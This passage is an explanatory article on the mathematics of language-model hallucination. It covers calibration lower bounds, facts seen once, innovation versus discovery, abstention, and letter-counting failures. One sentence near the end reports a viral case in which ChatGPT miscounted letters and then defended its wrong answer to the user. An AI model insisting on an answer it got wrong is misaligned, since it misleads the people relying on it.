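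Even six-state machines are hard to decide. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* page listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once, although volunteers had simulated all of them for at least 10¹³ steps. One of these machines, Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly applies a simple rule that multiplies by about 1.5. It halts only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. By a probabilistic estimate, the chance of this is below one in 10²²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

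A sound system still has to answer UNKNOWN about Antihydra, because nobody has a proof, even though "It almost certainly runs forever" would be an honest answer. Soundness in Imamura's sense is therefore stricter than honesty. A system limited to Yes, No and Abstain can't express a well-founded opinion that falls short of proof.

### Questions that are decidable but too costly

The obstruction disappears in some parts of mathematics. Presburger arithmetic covers whole numbers and addition but not general multiplication. It can express "every number is even or odd", since an even number is some number added to itself, but it can't define prime numbers. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every sentence of this theory. Imamura also gives the example of the elementary theory of the real numbers, which does include multiplication. For both theories, a program can be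 sound and answer every question, though a deployed language model won't necessarily do so.

A decision procedure can take far too long, however. Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* that any decision procedure for addition on the real numbers takes more than 2 to the power cn steps on the worst sentences of length n, where c is a fixed positive number. For Presburger arithmetic, the lower bound is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with n. An exponent of 256 already means about 10⁷⁷ steps. Practical software avoids much of this computation by handling only sentences without nested phrases like "for every x there is a y". A program that accepts all sentences needs a step limit and must answer "I don't know" when it reaches that limit, like the prover for Peano arithmetic.

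Kalai and colleagues describe a case in which the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. Two people encrypt random messages with a secret key. A language model trains on questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", paired with the correct messages. Anyone who has the key can answer such questions immediately. Without the key, a program could in principle try every possible key until one fits the training examples, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

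The proof turns the model into a codebreaker. Let m be the number of possible messages. The codebreaker accepts a message as the decryption of h if the model gives it a probability above 1/(m − 1). It then has to distinguish correct pairs of h and message from mismatched ones. Its advantage over guessing is 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right. If the encryption is secure enough to keep this advantage below β, the model gives wrong decryptions with a probability of at least

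1 − β − 2/(m − 1) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing the share of the model's replies that are above the probability threshold with the share of training answers above it. With a million messages, β = 0.01 and δ = 0, the model is wrong at least 98.99% of the time.

The bound holds even though "I don't know" counts as a valid reply, yet a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. These facts are compatible because δ is large for such a model. The model gives its only reply with probability 1, so all its replies are above the threshold. The training answers are always messages, to which the model gives probability 0, so none of them are above the threshold. The difference between these two shares is δ, which is therefore 1, so the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. To avoid errors, the model has to depart from its training text, which contains an answer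 to every question and no abstentions. It also has to leave all these questions unanswered, since it has no way to find the answers.

### Everyday questions

This is a worst-case result, like the theorems about forced errors. Imamura notes that it is not an estimate of how often deployed models hallucinate. It also doesn't justify a wrong answer from a system that could abstain.

The theorem doesn't apply to most factual questions, because a finite table could hold the answers, such as the birthdays of everyone alive today. For these questions, a model lacks data and a way to check its answer. The step-limited prover checks a proof before it answers, but nothing in the question "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?" helps a model check whether "1 April" is right. Unless the model can consult a reliable record, it has to decide whether to abstain by estimating how likely it is to be right. Developers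 can try to improve that estimate through training, but they can't use computability theory to predict how good it will be.

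## Calibrated models and facts seen only once

A model can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it has read. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a lower bound on how often a model makes false claims about facts of this kind, provided its output matches the source of its training text closely enough.

### Arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if the rest of the training data gives no way to infer it, and systematic if it follows from a rule. "572 < 120,523" is systematic, because anyone who understands numbers can confirm it without having seen it before. A birthday is arbitrary, as is their main example, a social media post about who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. They call any plausible statement of an arbitrary kind a "factoid", whether true or false, and the theorem applies only to factoids.

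They make the model's task easy in most other ways. The source never changes, the training documents are independent draws from it, each document contains at most one factoid, and all the factoids are true. The model writes without a prompt, so no prompt can mislead it. (Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to prompts and abstention.) The model can use any learning method and unlimited computing power. If hallucinations arise even under these conditions, neither bad data nor a particular architecture can fully explain them.

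### Estimating what the data left out

The floor depends on the missing mass, which the Good–Turing method estimates from the number of facts seen once. The ten birthday notices described earlier show why this works. Six were about Einstein, two about the mayor, and one each about two other people. If we remove one notice at random, the chance that its fact is missing from the other nine is 2 in 10, because only two of the notices contain a fact that appears once. The next notice from the source is in almost the same position, but it follows ten notices instead of nine. On average, the estimate therefore exceeds the true missing mass by no more than 1/n, where n is the number of documents.

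The error for a particular training set can be larger, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An estimate from ten notices is very imprecise, while one from a million documents is within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability, whatever the source.

Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a corpus the size of the web, because developers deliberately remove duplicate documents and because, in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once no matter how much is collected. Most of these facts are unremarkable, such as details in the minutes of a public meeting. Kalai and Vempala give the hypothetical example of half of all lunch posts occurring only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. They don't measure how common such facts are in any real corpus.

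### Measuring miscalibration

Suppose that the source of the ten notices covers 1,000 people. There are 365,000 possible statements of the form "this person was born on this date", of which 1,000 are true and four are in the training data. Suppose also that the missing mass is exactly 20%. Two simple models could come out of training:

- The repeater prints one of the four notices it has seen, each with probability 0.25.
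- The spreader prints each of the four with probability 0.2, and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the 364,996 statements it hasn't seen.

If g(y) is the model's probability for statement y, and p̄(y) is the source's average probability in y's group (all statements with the same g(y)), then

miscalibration = ½ · Σ |p̄(y) − g(y)|

where the sum runs over all statements. The result lies between 0 and 1. (For models with many different probabilities, Kalai and Vempala use a limited number of groups, each covering a range of probabilities and roughly the same share of the model's output.)

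| | Each seen statement | All unseen statements together | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, after averaging | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Repeater | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Spreader | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 19.9% |

The spreader is perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate almost equal to the missing mass, since only 996 of the unseen statements are true. The repeater never hallucinates, but its miscalibration equals the missing mass.

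Good prediction scores don't guarantee that a trained model will resemble the spreader. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that prints "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its average prediction loss per document exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That difference is small compared with the information in a long document.

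However, training would probably remove such a quirk. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made any simple adjustment that would improve a model's predictions, such as lowering its confidence whenever it is 70% sure but only 60% accurate. Their measurements support this for base models, but they measured confidence in answers to questions, not distribution calibration. Kalai and Vempala concede that their own measure is intractable to compute for many models. It is therefore plausible that base models are close to calibrated in this sense, but this has not been measured.

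### The lower bound, term by term

The theorem needs two more assumptions. The first, sparsity, is that false factoids outnumber true ones by at least eˢ to 1, for some number s. The second, regularity, is that given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source's output.

Regularity doesn't have to hold exactly. A notice that gives Einstein's birthday rules out his other 364 possible dates, making them less likely than the dates for an unseen person. Kalai and Vempala allow the most likely unseen factoid to be up to r times as likely as the average one, and multiply the sparsity term by r. In the town of 1,000 people, if all dates are equally common, r is only about 1.004.

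Corollary 1 of their paper states the result for the regular case. With probability at least 1 − δ over possible worlds and training sets, and for any learning method,

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

S is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of documents n, and M is the miscalibration. For 99% certainty, δ is 0.01, so the third term becomes 300e⁻ˢ and the last becomes about 6.2/√n. (The paper's introduction rounds 6.2 up to 7, and the constant of 60 that it mentions there should be 300.)

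Take a million lunch posts containing 200,000 facts seen once, and suppose that there are 100,000 false lunches for every true one:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Facts seen once, S | 20% |
| Sparsity, 300 / 100,000 | −0.3% |
| Sampling error, 6.2 / 1,000 | −0.6% |
| Floor | 19.1% − M |

A perfectly calibrated model would make up at least 19% of the lunches it reports. With 5% miscalibration the guaranteed minimum falls to about 14%, and with 20% there is no guaranteed minimum.

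The result is much weaker for birthdays because there are only 364 false dates for each true one. The sparsity term is therefore 300/364, or 82%, and the bound falls below zero. At 90% certainty, the bound for a million notices with the same share of facts seen once is about 11%. The weaker result reflects a limitation of the proof technique and doesn't suggest that models are better at birthdays than at lunches.

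A real corpus contains many kinds of facts, and a further corollary gives a separate lower bound on the hallucination rate for each kind, based on the share of those facts seen only once and the model's miscalibration on them. A model could therefore have to make up what people ate for lunch while having no statistical reason to make up book titles.

### How the proof works

All statements in the training data are true, so every hallucination is an unseen statement. The argument follows the probability of unseen statements from the source to the model:

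1. By the Good–Turing estimate, the source gives unseen statements a total probability of about S.
2. The model gives them nearly as much, apart from its miscalibration. Averaging can move some probability from unseen to seen statements when both are in one group, but seen statements are such a small minority that the expected loss is at most e⁻ˢ.
3. Nearly all of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. Each unseen statement has a chance of at most e⁻ˢ of being true, and the training data give no hint which ones are, so no way of distributing the probability does better on average.

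Steps 2 and 3 together lose at most 2e⁻ˢ on average over the possible worlds, but they could lose more in an unusual one. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. With k = 3/(2δ), the loss therefore reaches 3e⁻ˢ/δ with probability at most 2δ/3. The remaining δ/3 covers the chance that the Good–Turing estimate is too high by more than the square-root term.

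Kalai and Vempala also prove a matching upper bound, so nobody can raise this lower bound much in general. Their example, the spreader, has a hallucination rate of at most S, the share of facts seen once, for any source. With a million documents, its miscalibration is below 0.75% with 99% probability. The spreader is a terrible language model, but it shows that a model can be almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinate at a rate no higher than S.

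*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* says, despite its title, that its bound "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The repeater, for example, does not hallucinate. The paper uses the result to explain why developers follow pretraining with post-training, which reduces hallucination and worsens calibration.

### Errors that the theorem does not predict

The theorem doesn't explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic is systematic. It also doesn't explain why models add invented details when they summarise a document, because a program could in principle check the summary against the document and filter out the unsupported details.

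It also doesn't explain invented references, which were among the most notorious hallucinations when the paper appeared. A published article is usually mentioned in several places, such as the author's CV, library indexes and other articles' bibliographies, so few references should be facts seen only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause, since a model must store much besides article titles.

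*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 by asking for computer science references in a fixed format that left no room for "I don't know." Accuracy rose strongly with a paper's citation count, and the model reproduced bibliographic details almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues observe that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. But the missing mass can't explain why a paper with 50 citations is harder to recall than one with 1,000, because both have probably appeared in the training data more than once. Errors on moderately cited papers more likely come from how models learn and store facts, so better training could remove them without making the model less calibrated.

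### Testing the prediction on small models

A lower bound on the hallucination rate doesn't determine how far above it real models will be. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether the share of facts seen once predicts the hallucination rate. They started with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They copied every fact a random number of times and drew 10,000 training rows from the result. They could vary the share seen once from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly they copied the facts.

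As this share rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The rate reached only half the share of facts seen once, which is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. The false rows arise because a bigram model picks a year that followed the genre somewhere in its data, and that year may belong to a different film.

They then fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models, small transformers from before the chatbot era, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job and employer. The share of training facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and again the models hallucinated less when the share was lower.

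To separate the effect of miscalibration, Miao and Kearns kept the share of facts seen once fixed and made the models overconfident about some of them. In the bigram models, they gave extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training examples, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving extra weight to all the examples had no effect, because the relative frequencies were then the same as before. In the transformers, they repeated a small part of the training data several times, either early or late in fine-tuning:

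| Models | Repetition early | Repetition late |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (small and large) | Little effect on hallucination | Less hallucination, by about 40% in the main T5-Small test |
| GPT-2 (medium and large) | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination |

Miao and Kearns emphasise the 40% reduction, which came from repeating 5% of the examples ten times when 27.65% of the facts appeared once. The GPT-2 results are much less impressive, but they are more relevant to current chatbots, which share GPT-2's decoder-only design. With repetition, T5-Small's accuracy when asked for a specific fact stayed roughly the same, whereas without repetition it continued to improve. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might also bring up the repeated facts too often.

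The experiments confirm that facts seen only once contribute to hallucination in small models trained on one type of fact. They don't show how much of a modern model's hallucination comes from such facts.

### Two opposite kinds of miscalibration

Miscalibration does not necessarily reduce hallucination. A larger M lowers the minimum hallucination rate, but a model's actual rate can be far above that minimum. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) repeated the bigram experiment with 25,000 possible statements about a person, a food and a place. Of these, 2,000 were true, and 200 draws from the true ones formed the training data. Repeating some training facts reduced hallucination modestly and unevenly. They also added random noise to the model's counts, as differential privacy does to hide the influence of individual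 training records. The noise also made the model less calibrated, but the model hallucinated more as they added more noise.

They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to write encyclopedia articles. For articles on AI topics, an automatic checker marked 37.7% of the model's claims correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after training with the stronger of two noise settings.

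Of the two kinds of miscalibration, repetition moves probability towards statements in the training data, while noise spreads it over statements outside it. Das and Srivastava capture this difference with a model's innovation rate, which is the total probability that the model gives to statements absent from its training data. The repeater's innovation rate is 0 and the spreader's is 20%.

### Innovation and hallucination

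Hallucination requires innovation, because the training data contain only true statements. Das and Srivastava prove that, conversely, innovation almost always makes hallucination possible. Suppose at most K statements are true and |U| statements are unseen. Regularity makes all unseen statements equally likely to be true, so any unseen statement the model can produce is true with probability at most K/|U|. If it is false, the model can hallucinate. Das and Srivastava therefore call innovation "an almost characterization of hallucination."

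That result is about whether a model can ever hallucinate, and most real models give every string some probability, so it adds little in practice. Their result about rates is more useful. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (δ|U|))

If about one in 100,000 unseen statements about lunches is true, then with 99% certainty, at least 99.9% of the new lunch statements the model generates are false. For birthdays, the same reasoning gives about 72%, whereas the earlier bound gave no useful figure at that level of certainty.

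The new bound also needs only the part of the regularity assumption that concerns which statements are true. Under that weaker assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the number of documents, so it is uninformative for very large corpora. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so it shows that even a very large corpus wouldn't let a model innovate safely.

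A second bound holds even when the model puts high probability on a few unseen statements. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. A model that spreads its probability thinly must put some of it on false statements, because only K statements can be true, and if it concentrates on one statement instead, that statement is almost certainly false.

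For arbitrary facts, giving up calibration reduces hallucination only if the model also stops producing unseen statements. It can repeat statements from its training data, as the repeater does, or output "I don't know", which contains no factoid. Either way, if the source's missing mass is 20%, the model's miscalibration must be about 20% too. Other kinds of miscalibration don't help, as the noise experiment illustrates.

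There is little experimental support for the link. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and found that the share of output texts that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment mostly measured how often the models wrote nonsense. When Das and Srivastava repeated Miao and Kearns's experiment with biographical facts, innovation and hallucination rates were equal, which Das and Srivastava say one might expect from data with so little structure. They leave open whether the relationship holds in modern language models.

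### New truths that follow from a rule

A calculator can print a sum that nobody has written down before, and the sum is still correct. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes regularity, which fails for arithmetic. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can tell which unseen sums are true, so unseen statements aren't all equally uncertain.

The failure is explicit in the version of the theorem with the factor r, where the guarantee that an innovating model can hallucinate holds with probability 1 − rK/|U|. If even one unseen statement is certainly true, r has to be at least |U|/K, and the guarantee falls to zero. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge the same effect for lunches, since some people eat the same thing every day and a model that learns their habits can describe new lunches correctly.

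Language models can also produce new truths much more valuable than a sum. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) mention two results that AI models contributed to while the paper was being written. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials, and the other is a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that blows up in finite time. Neither result was in any training data, so a model that avoided hallucination by never innovating could not have helped find them.

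Rules about the everyday world are less reliable than those of mathematics. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) discusses models that learn during fine-tuning that Alice lives in Paris and then infer that Alice speaks French. It proposes that the same mechanism of association produces both correct inferences and hallucinations. If so, training a model not to make such associations would remove some of its knowledge along with its errors.

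### Between a rule and a guess

The inference about Alice is likely but not certain, so it lies somewhere between a sum and a birthday. Uzunoglu and colleagues extend Kalai and Vempala's framework to cover such cases. They point out that under the original assumptions, no learning method could be expected to discover anything, since almost every unseen statement it might produce is false. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling them. If each frontier statement that a model produces has a probability q of being true, the model can expect

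q / (1 − q)

discoveries for each hallucination. At q = 0.9 it makes nine discoveries per hallucination, and at q = 0.5 it makes one. For the lunches above, where q is about 1 in 100,000, there is about one true invention for every 100,000 false ones. Das and Srivastava's near-equivalence describes this last case, and it breaks down as q rises.

To test their framework, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on the November 2024 version of a materials database and asked them for formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. For each material, the model received the chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. Only an exact match with the recorded formula counted as a discovery, so some of the "hallucinations" may be valid materials that the database doesn't list.

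With 16 attempts per material, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas when no combination of elements appeared only once in its training data, and 27.8% when every combination appeared only once. The same kind of data that raises the minimum hallucination rate therefore also improved discovery. The improvement remained in a separate experiment that held the total number of combinations fixed, which counts against the explanation that the data were more varied. Training on the same examples three or five times increased miscalibration and removed the improvement in discovery.

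On materials held back from the 2024 database, more combinations seen once led to more discoveries and more hallucinations, as the theory predicts. On the newer materials, 98–99% of the output was absent from the training data in every case, but within that output, discoveries rose and hallucinations fell. Two models can therefore produce unseen statements at the same rate but hallucinate at different rates, which shouldn't happen if all such statements are equally likely to be true.

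Even the best of these models got most materials wrong after 16 attempts. Wrong guesses do less harm when somebody can test them, as a laboratory can test a formula or a computer can check a proof. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination while innovation continues. Such feedback requires a way to tell which new statements are true, and the training data provide no way to check a birthday that doesn't appear in them.

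## Why generating true statements is harder than recognising them

A model that has never seen a person's birthday can't write it correctly, or pick it from a list of dates, except by luck. Kalai and colleagues link these two failures. They use a language model's own probabilities to judge whether statements are valid, and prove that a calibrated model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges statements. Their bound covers any cause of misjudgment, including a rule that the model is too weak to apply, while Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound covered only arbitrary facts.

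### The "Is it valid?" test

As before, the plausible strings divide into valid strings and errors, and the training text contains no errors. The test is to decide whether each string it contains is valid. Half the test strings, such as "There are 2 D's in LADDER", are drawn from the same distribution as the training text, so common statements appear often. The other half are errors, such as "There are 3 L's in SPELL", and every error is equally likely to be chosen. Random guessing gives the wrong answer half the time.

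Let E be the number of possible errors. We can use a language model to take the test by accepting every string that the model gives a probability above 1/E and rejecting the rest. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model generated only errors, all equally likely.

Telling true statements from false ones is easier when the statements follow a rule than when they are arbitrary. In their announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare the task to labelling photographs of pets, where an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs but not to predict the pets' birthdays.

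### The bound and its proof

Let m be the misclassification rate on this test and V the number of valid strings. Then

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

As in the encryption example, δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the strings the model accepts.

The proof only has to keep track of where the probability goes. Each error has a 1/(2E) chance of being the test string, and each valid string has half its probability under the source. Doubling the misclassification rate therefore gives

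2m = (number of accepted errors)/E + (source's probability of rejected strings)

The two parts correspond to two kinds of error in the model's writing:

1. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/E. It therefore writes accepted errors with a total probability of at least (number of accepted errors)/E.
2. The model's total probability for rejected strings differs from the source's by δ, because accepted and rejected strings together make up 100% in both cases. At most V of the rejected strings are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E. The remainder falls on errors. The model therefore writes rejected errors with a probability of at least (source's probability of rejected strings) − δ − V/E.

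Adding the two gives the bound. The proof doesn't rely on transformers, next-word prediction or training, so the inequality holds for every probability distribution over strings, including that of a chatbot after post-training. Only the sizes of m and δ vary between models.

### Birthdays as questions and answers

Users normally ask models questions, so Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to prompts. Each test item now pairs a randomly drawn question with either the source's reply or a random wrong one. V becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question, and E the smallest number of wrong replies to any question. The extension assumes that the training text consists of correct dialogues with the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but expect error rates to be even higher when it fails.

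A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the misclassification rate is 10%, the error rate is at least

20% − 2/364 − δ = 19.5% − δ

Suppose that people ask about 1,000 birthdays equally often, and that the training text always replies with a date. A model has learned 800 of the dates and knows nothing about the other 200. It could handle those 200 in several ways:

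| Reply about an unknown birthday | m | δ | Guaranteed minimum | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, equally often | 10% | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| One invented date per person, always the same | 10% | 19.9% | None | 19.9% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 20% | None | 0 |

The misclassification rate is the same in every row because none of these models can recognise the 200 missing dates. For each of them, the first model gives every possible date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It is calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly the guaranteed minimum. The other two models are miscalibrated by nearly the same amount, but one always guesses and the other never does, so a large δ allows a low error rate but does not guarantee one.

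The table also shows that generating true statements is harder than recognising them only for a model that must also resemble its source. The slogan version of the theorem omits this condition. Presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala summarised it as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate", but immediately added that this can't be true, because a model could always say "I don't know".

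### "I don't know" in the training text

People often admit ignorance in writing, so one might hope that a base model would learn to abstain from their example. Kalai and colleagues test this idea on arbitrary facts. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The source gives that answer with some fixed probability, which can differ between questions, and otherwise says "I don't know". Let S be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, ignoring abstentions, divided by the number of examples N. With 99% probability, any learning method produces a model with

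error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays with S at 20%, a calibrated model's minimum is 7.7% with a million examples and 18.0% with a hundred million. Kalai and Vempala's bound gave no useful figure for birthdays at the same level of certainty.

A trained model can't depend on answers it never saw, so the proof can treat the correct answers to unseen questions as if they were drawn after training ends. Suppose the model accepts k of the 365 dates for an unseen person. It then rejects the right date with probability (365 − k)/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability k/365. These two error rates average to one half for any k, so the model does no better than chance on unseen questions.

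Abstentions in the training text don't help much because a calibrated model copies how often they occur. Suppose that half the replies to birthday questions in that text are "I don't know". The model in the first row of the table would then abstain on half the questions about the 200 unknown people and invent a date for the other half. Its error rate would fall from about 20% to about 10%, but it would also say "I don't know" half the time about the 800 birthdays it has learned. The abstentions reflect what the writers didn't know, which has little to do with the gaps in the model's training. If writers abstain more often about obscure people, the model's abstentions will be more useful, but nothing makes them coincide exactly with the questions it can't answer.

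### Models too weak for the pattern

Some errors concern facts that do follow a rule. If no model of a given design can pass the "Is it valid?" test, the bound applies with m replaced by the lowest misclassification rate possible with that design.

The paper's example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Consider two prompts:

- "She lost it and was completely out of…"
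- "He lost it and was completely out of…"

The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both prompts, so it must assign the same probabilities after both. If it writes "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first prompt and q after the second. Its average error rate is one half, whatever q is and however much text it was trained on.

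A more general theorem gives the same figure. When every question has C possible replies, of which exactly one is valid, some acceptance threshold satisfies

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · m

The proof uses a threshold chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the chance of accepting a reply equals the model's probability for it. The chance that a test item is a right answer and the model rejects it is then half the error rate. The chance that it is a wrong answer and the model accepts it is half the error rate divided by C − 1. Adding the two and rearranging shows that the formula holds on average over thresholds, so it must hold for at least one. With C = 2 and m = 1/2, the minimum error rate is one half. The formula has no calibration term because "I don't know" is not a valid reply, which removes the harmless way of being miscalibrated.

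Miscounting letters is a more familiar failure. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, and some of their answers were as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 is a poorer model for this task. They add that models receive words as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so written reasoning helps by breaking the word into letters.

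Tokens make counting letters awkward but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of Ds in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 0 + 0. A model has a finite vocabulary, so it could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. Kalai and colleagues' category of "poor models" thus includes both failures that more training could fix, such as a modern model's miscounting, and failures that it can't, such as the pronoun errors of a trigram model with a two-word memory.

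Progress on letter counting has been uneven. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open-weight models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random answers. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), leading models now count the Rs in "strawberry" correctly when asked directly, but in November 2025 ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still made mistakes on slight variations of the question. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, which would explain why their success didn't extend to the variations. As late as September 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) described a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the Es in a word and then defended its answer.

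Developers can also remove the obstacle by converting existing models to read text byte by byte, or roughly one letter at a time. LMU Munich's *Language models that see every letter* (2026) describes a conversion that takes less than 1% of the training such a model normally needs and largely preserves its other abilities. No comparable change would provide a model with someone's unrecorded birthday.

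Kalai and colleagues also mention causes of error without proving separate theorems about them. A trick question, such as "Which is heavier, a pound of lead or a pound of feathers?", may be so unlike the training text that a model gets it wrong. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a base model may repeat.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The bound says little about a model with a large δ, so its relevance depends on whether pretraining makes δ small. Pretraining minimises the average of −log P(x) over the training text, a quantity called cross-entropy. Take a trained model, multiply the probabilities of all the strings it accepts by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. If Q is the model's original total probability for those strings and P is the source's, the average loss changes by

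ln(1 + (s − 1)Q) − P ln s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is Q − P, which has absolute value δ. Unless δ is zero, a slight change in s would therefore lower the loss. If a model puts 90% of its output above the threshold and the source puts only 80% there, the loss is lowest at s ≈ 0.44, which brings the model's share down to 80%. This lowers the loss by only about 0.06 bits per text, but the adjustment is so simple that any model flexible enough to make it should learn it during training.

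Calibration of this kind requires very little knowledge. A model that spreads its output evenly over all plausible strings puts none of them above the threshold, so its δ is zero even though it has learned nothing. This kind of calibration is also easier to measure than Kalai and Vempala's version, because an auditor can compare the shares of training texts and model texts that are above the threshold. However, the auditor needs to know E, which is simple for birthdays but not for free text.

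Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for confidence calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss. They also explain why the adjustment can be hard to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to predict its confidence in the final answer before it writes the first token. That is feasible for "What is the capital of France?" but usually not for a mathematical problem that takes many steps.

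Their experiments suggest that the type of training matters more than whether a model counts as a base model. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy, and one trained further on people's or models' preferences between answers. The first two were better calibrated, while the third was significantly miscalibrated. Their measure isn't δ, so this is only indirect evidence that an assistant trained purely to imitate example dialogues would face much the same pressure as a base model.

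Most of the miscalibrated assistants tested were overconfident, like the bluffing model in the table. So worse calibration after post-training is not by itself evidence that a model hallucinates less.

### Whether only base models must hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will err if it is close to calibrated and its training leaves it unable to recognise some valid statements. They write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", but even some base models could avoid them. As they point out, a model that matched its source exactly would never err, although it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

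For other models, the counterexample is the program with a database and a calculator described earlier. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out "3+8", but abstains on everything else. This single exception refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate. The program also satisfies the bound, because it abstains on questions that its source would answer, which makes its δ large.

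Hallucinations are inevitable for a model that remains calibrated to its data, but not for one that doesn't have to. This distinction reconciles two public statements that can sound contradictory. In their announcement, Kalai and colleagues reply to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable with "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." His co-author Vempala says in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, published in November 2026, that "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". In his talk for Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

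The database program is much weaker evidence about general assistants. Its builder checks the answers in advance, and a question is either in the database or not. An assistant has no such list of what it knows, so it has to estimate whether each answer is right. If it answers only when it is at least 90% confident, and its confidence is calibrated, up to one answer in ten can still be false. Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered. An assistant that answered only when it was certain would be as safe as the database program, but perhaps not much more useful.

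Hackaday's *Your LLM Won't Stop Lying Any Time Soon* (2025) describes the exception as a language model wrapped in a simple program that can use a calculator and a sheet of facts. That is closer to a real assistant, but the paper describes a different system. A language model can make mistakes when turning the user's words into a calculation or database query, so the result can be wrong for the user's question even if the calculator works correctly. The program in the paper avoids this by accepting only a fixed set of questions and well-formed sums.

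Measurements of real assistants show both the benefit of abstaining and how far they were from the database's perfect record in 2025. In their announcement, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions:

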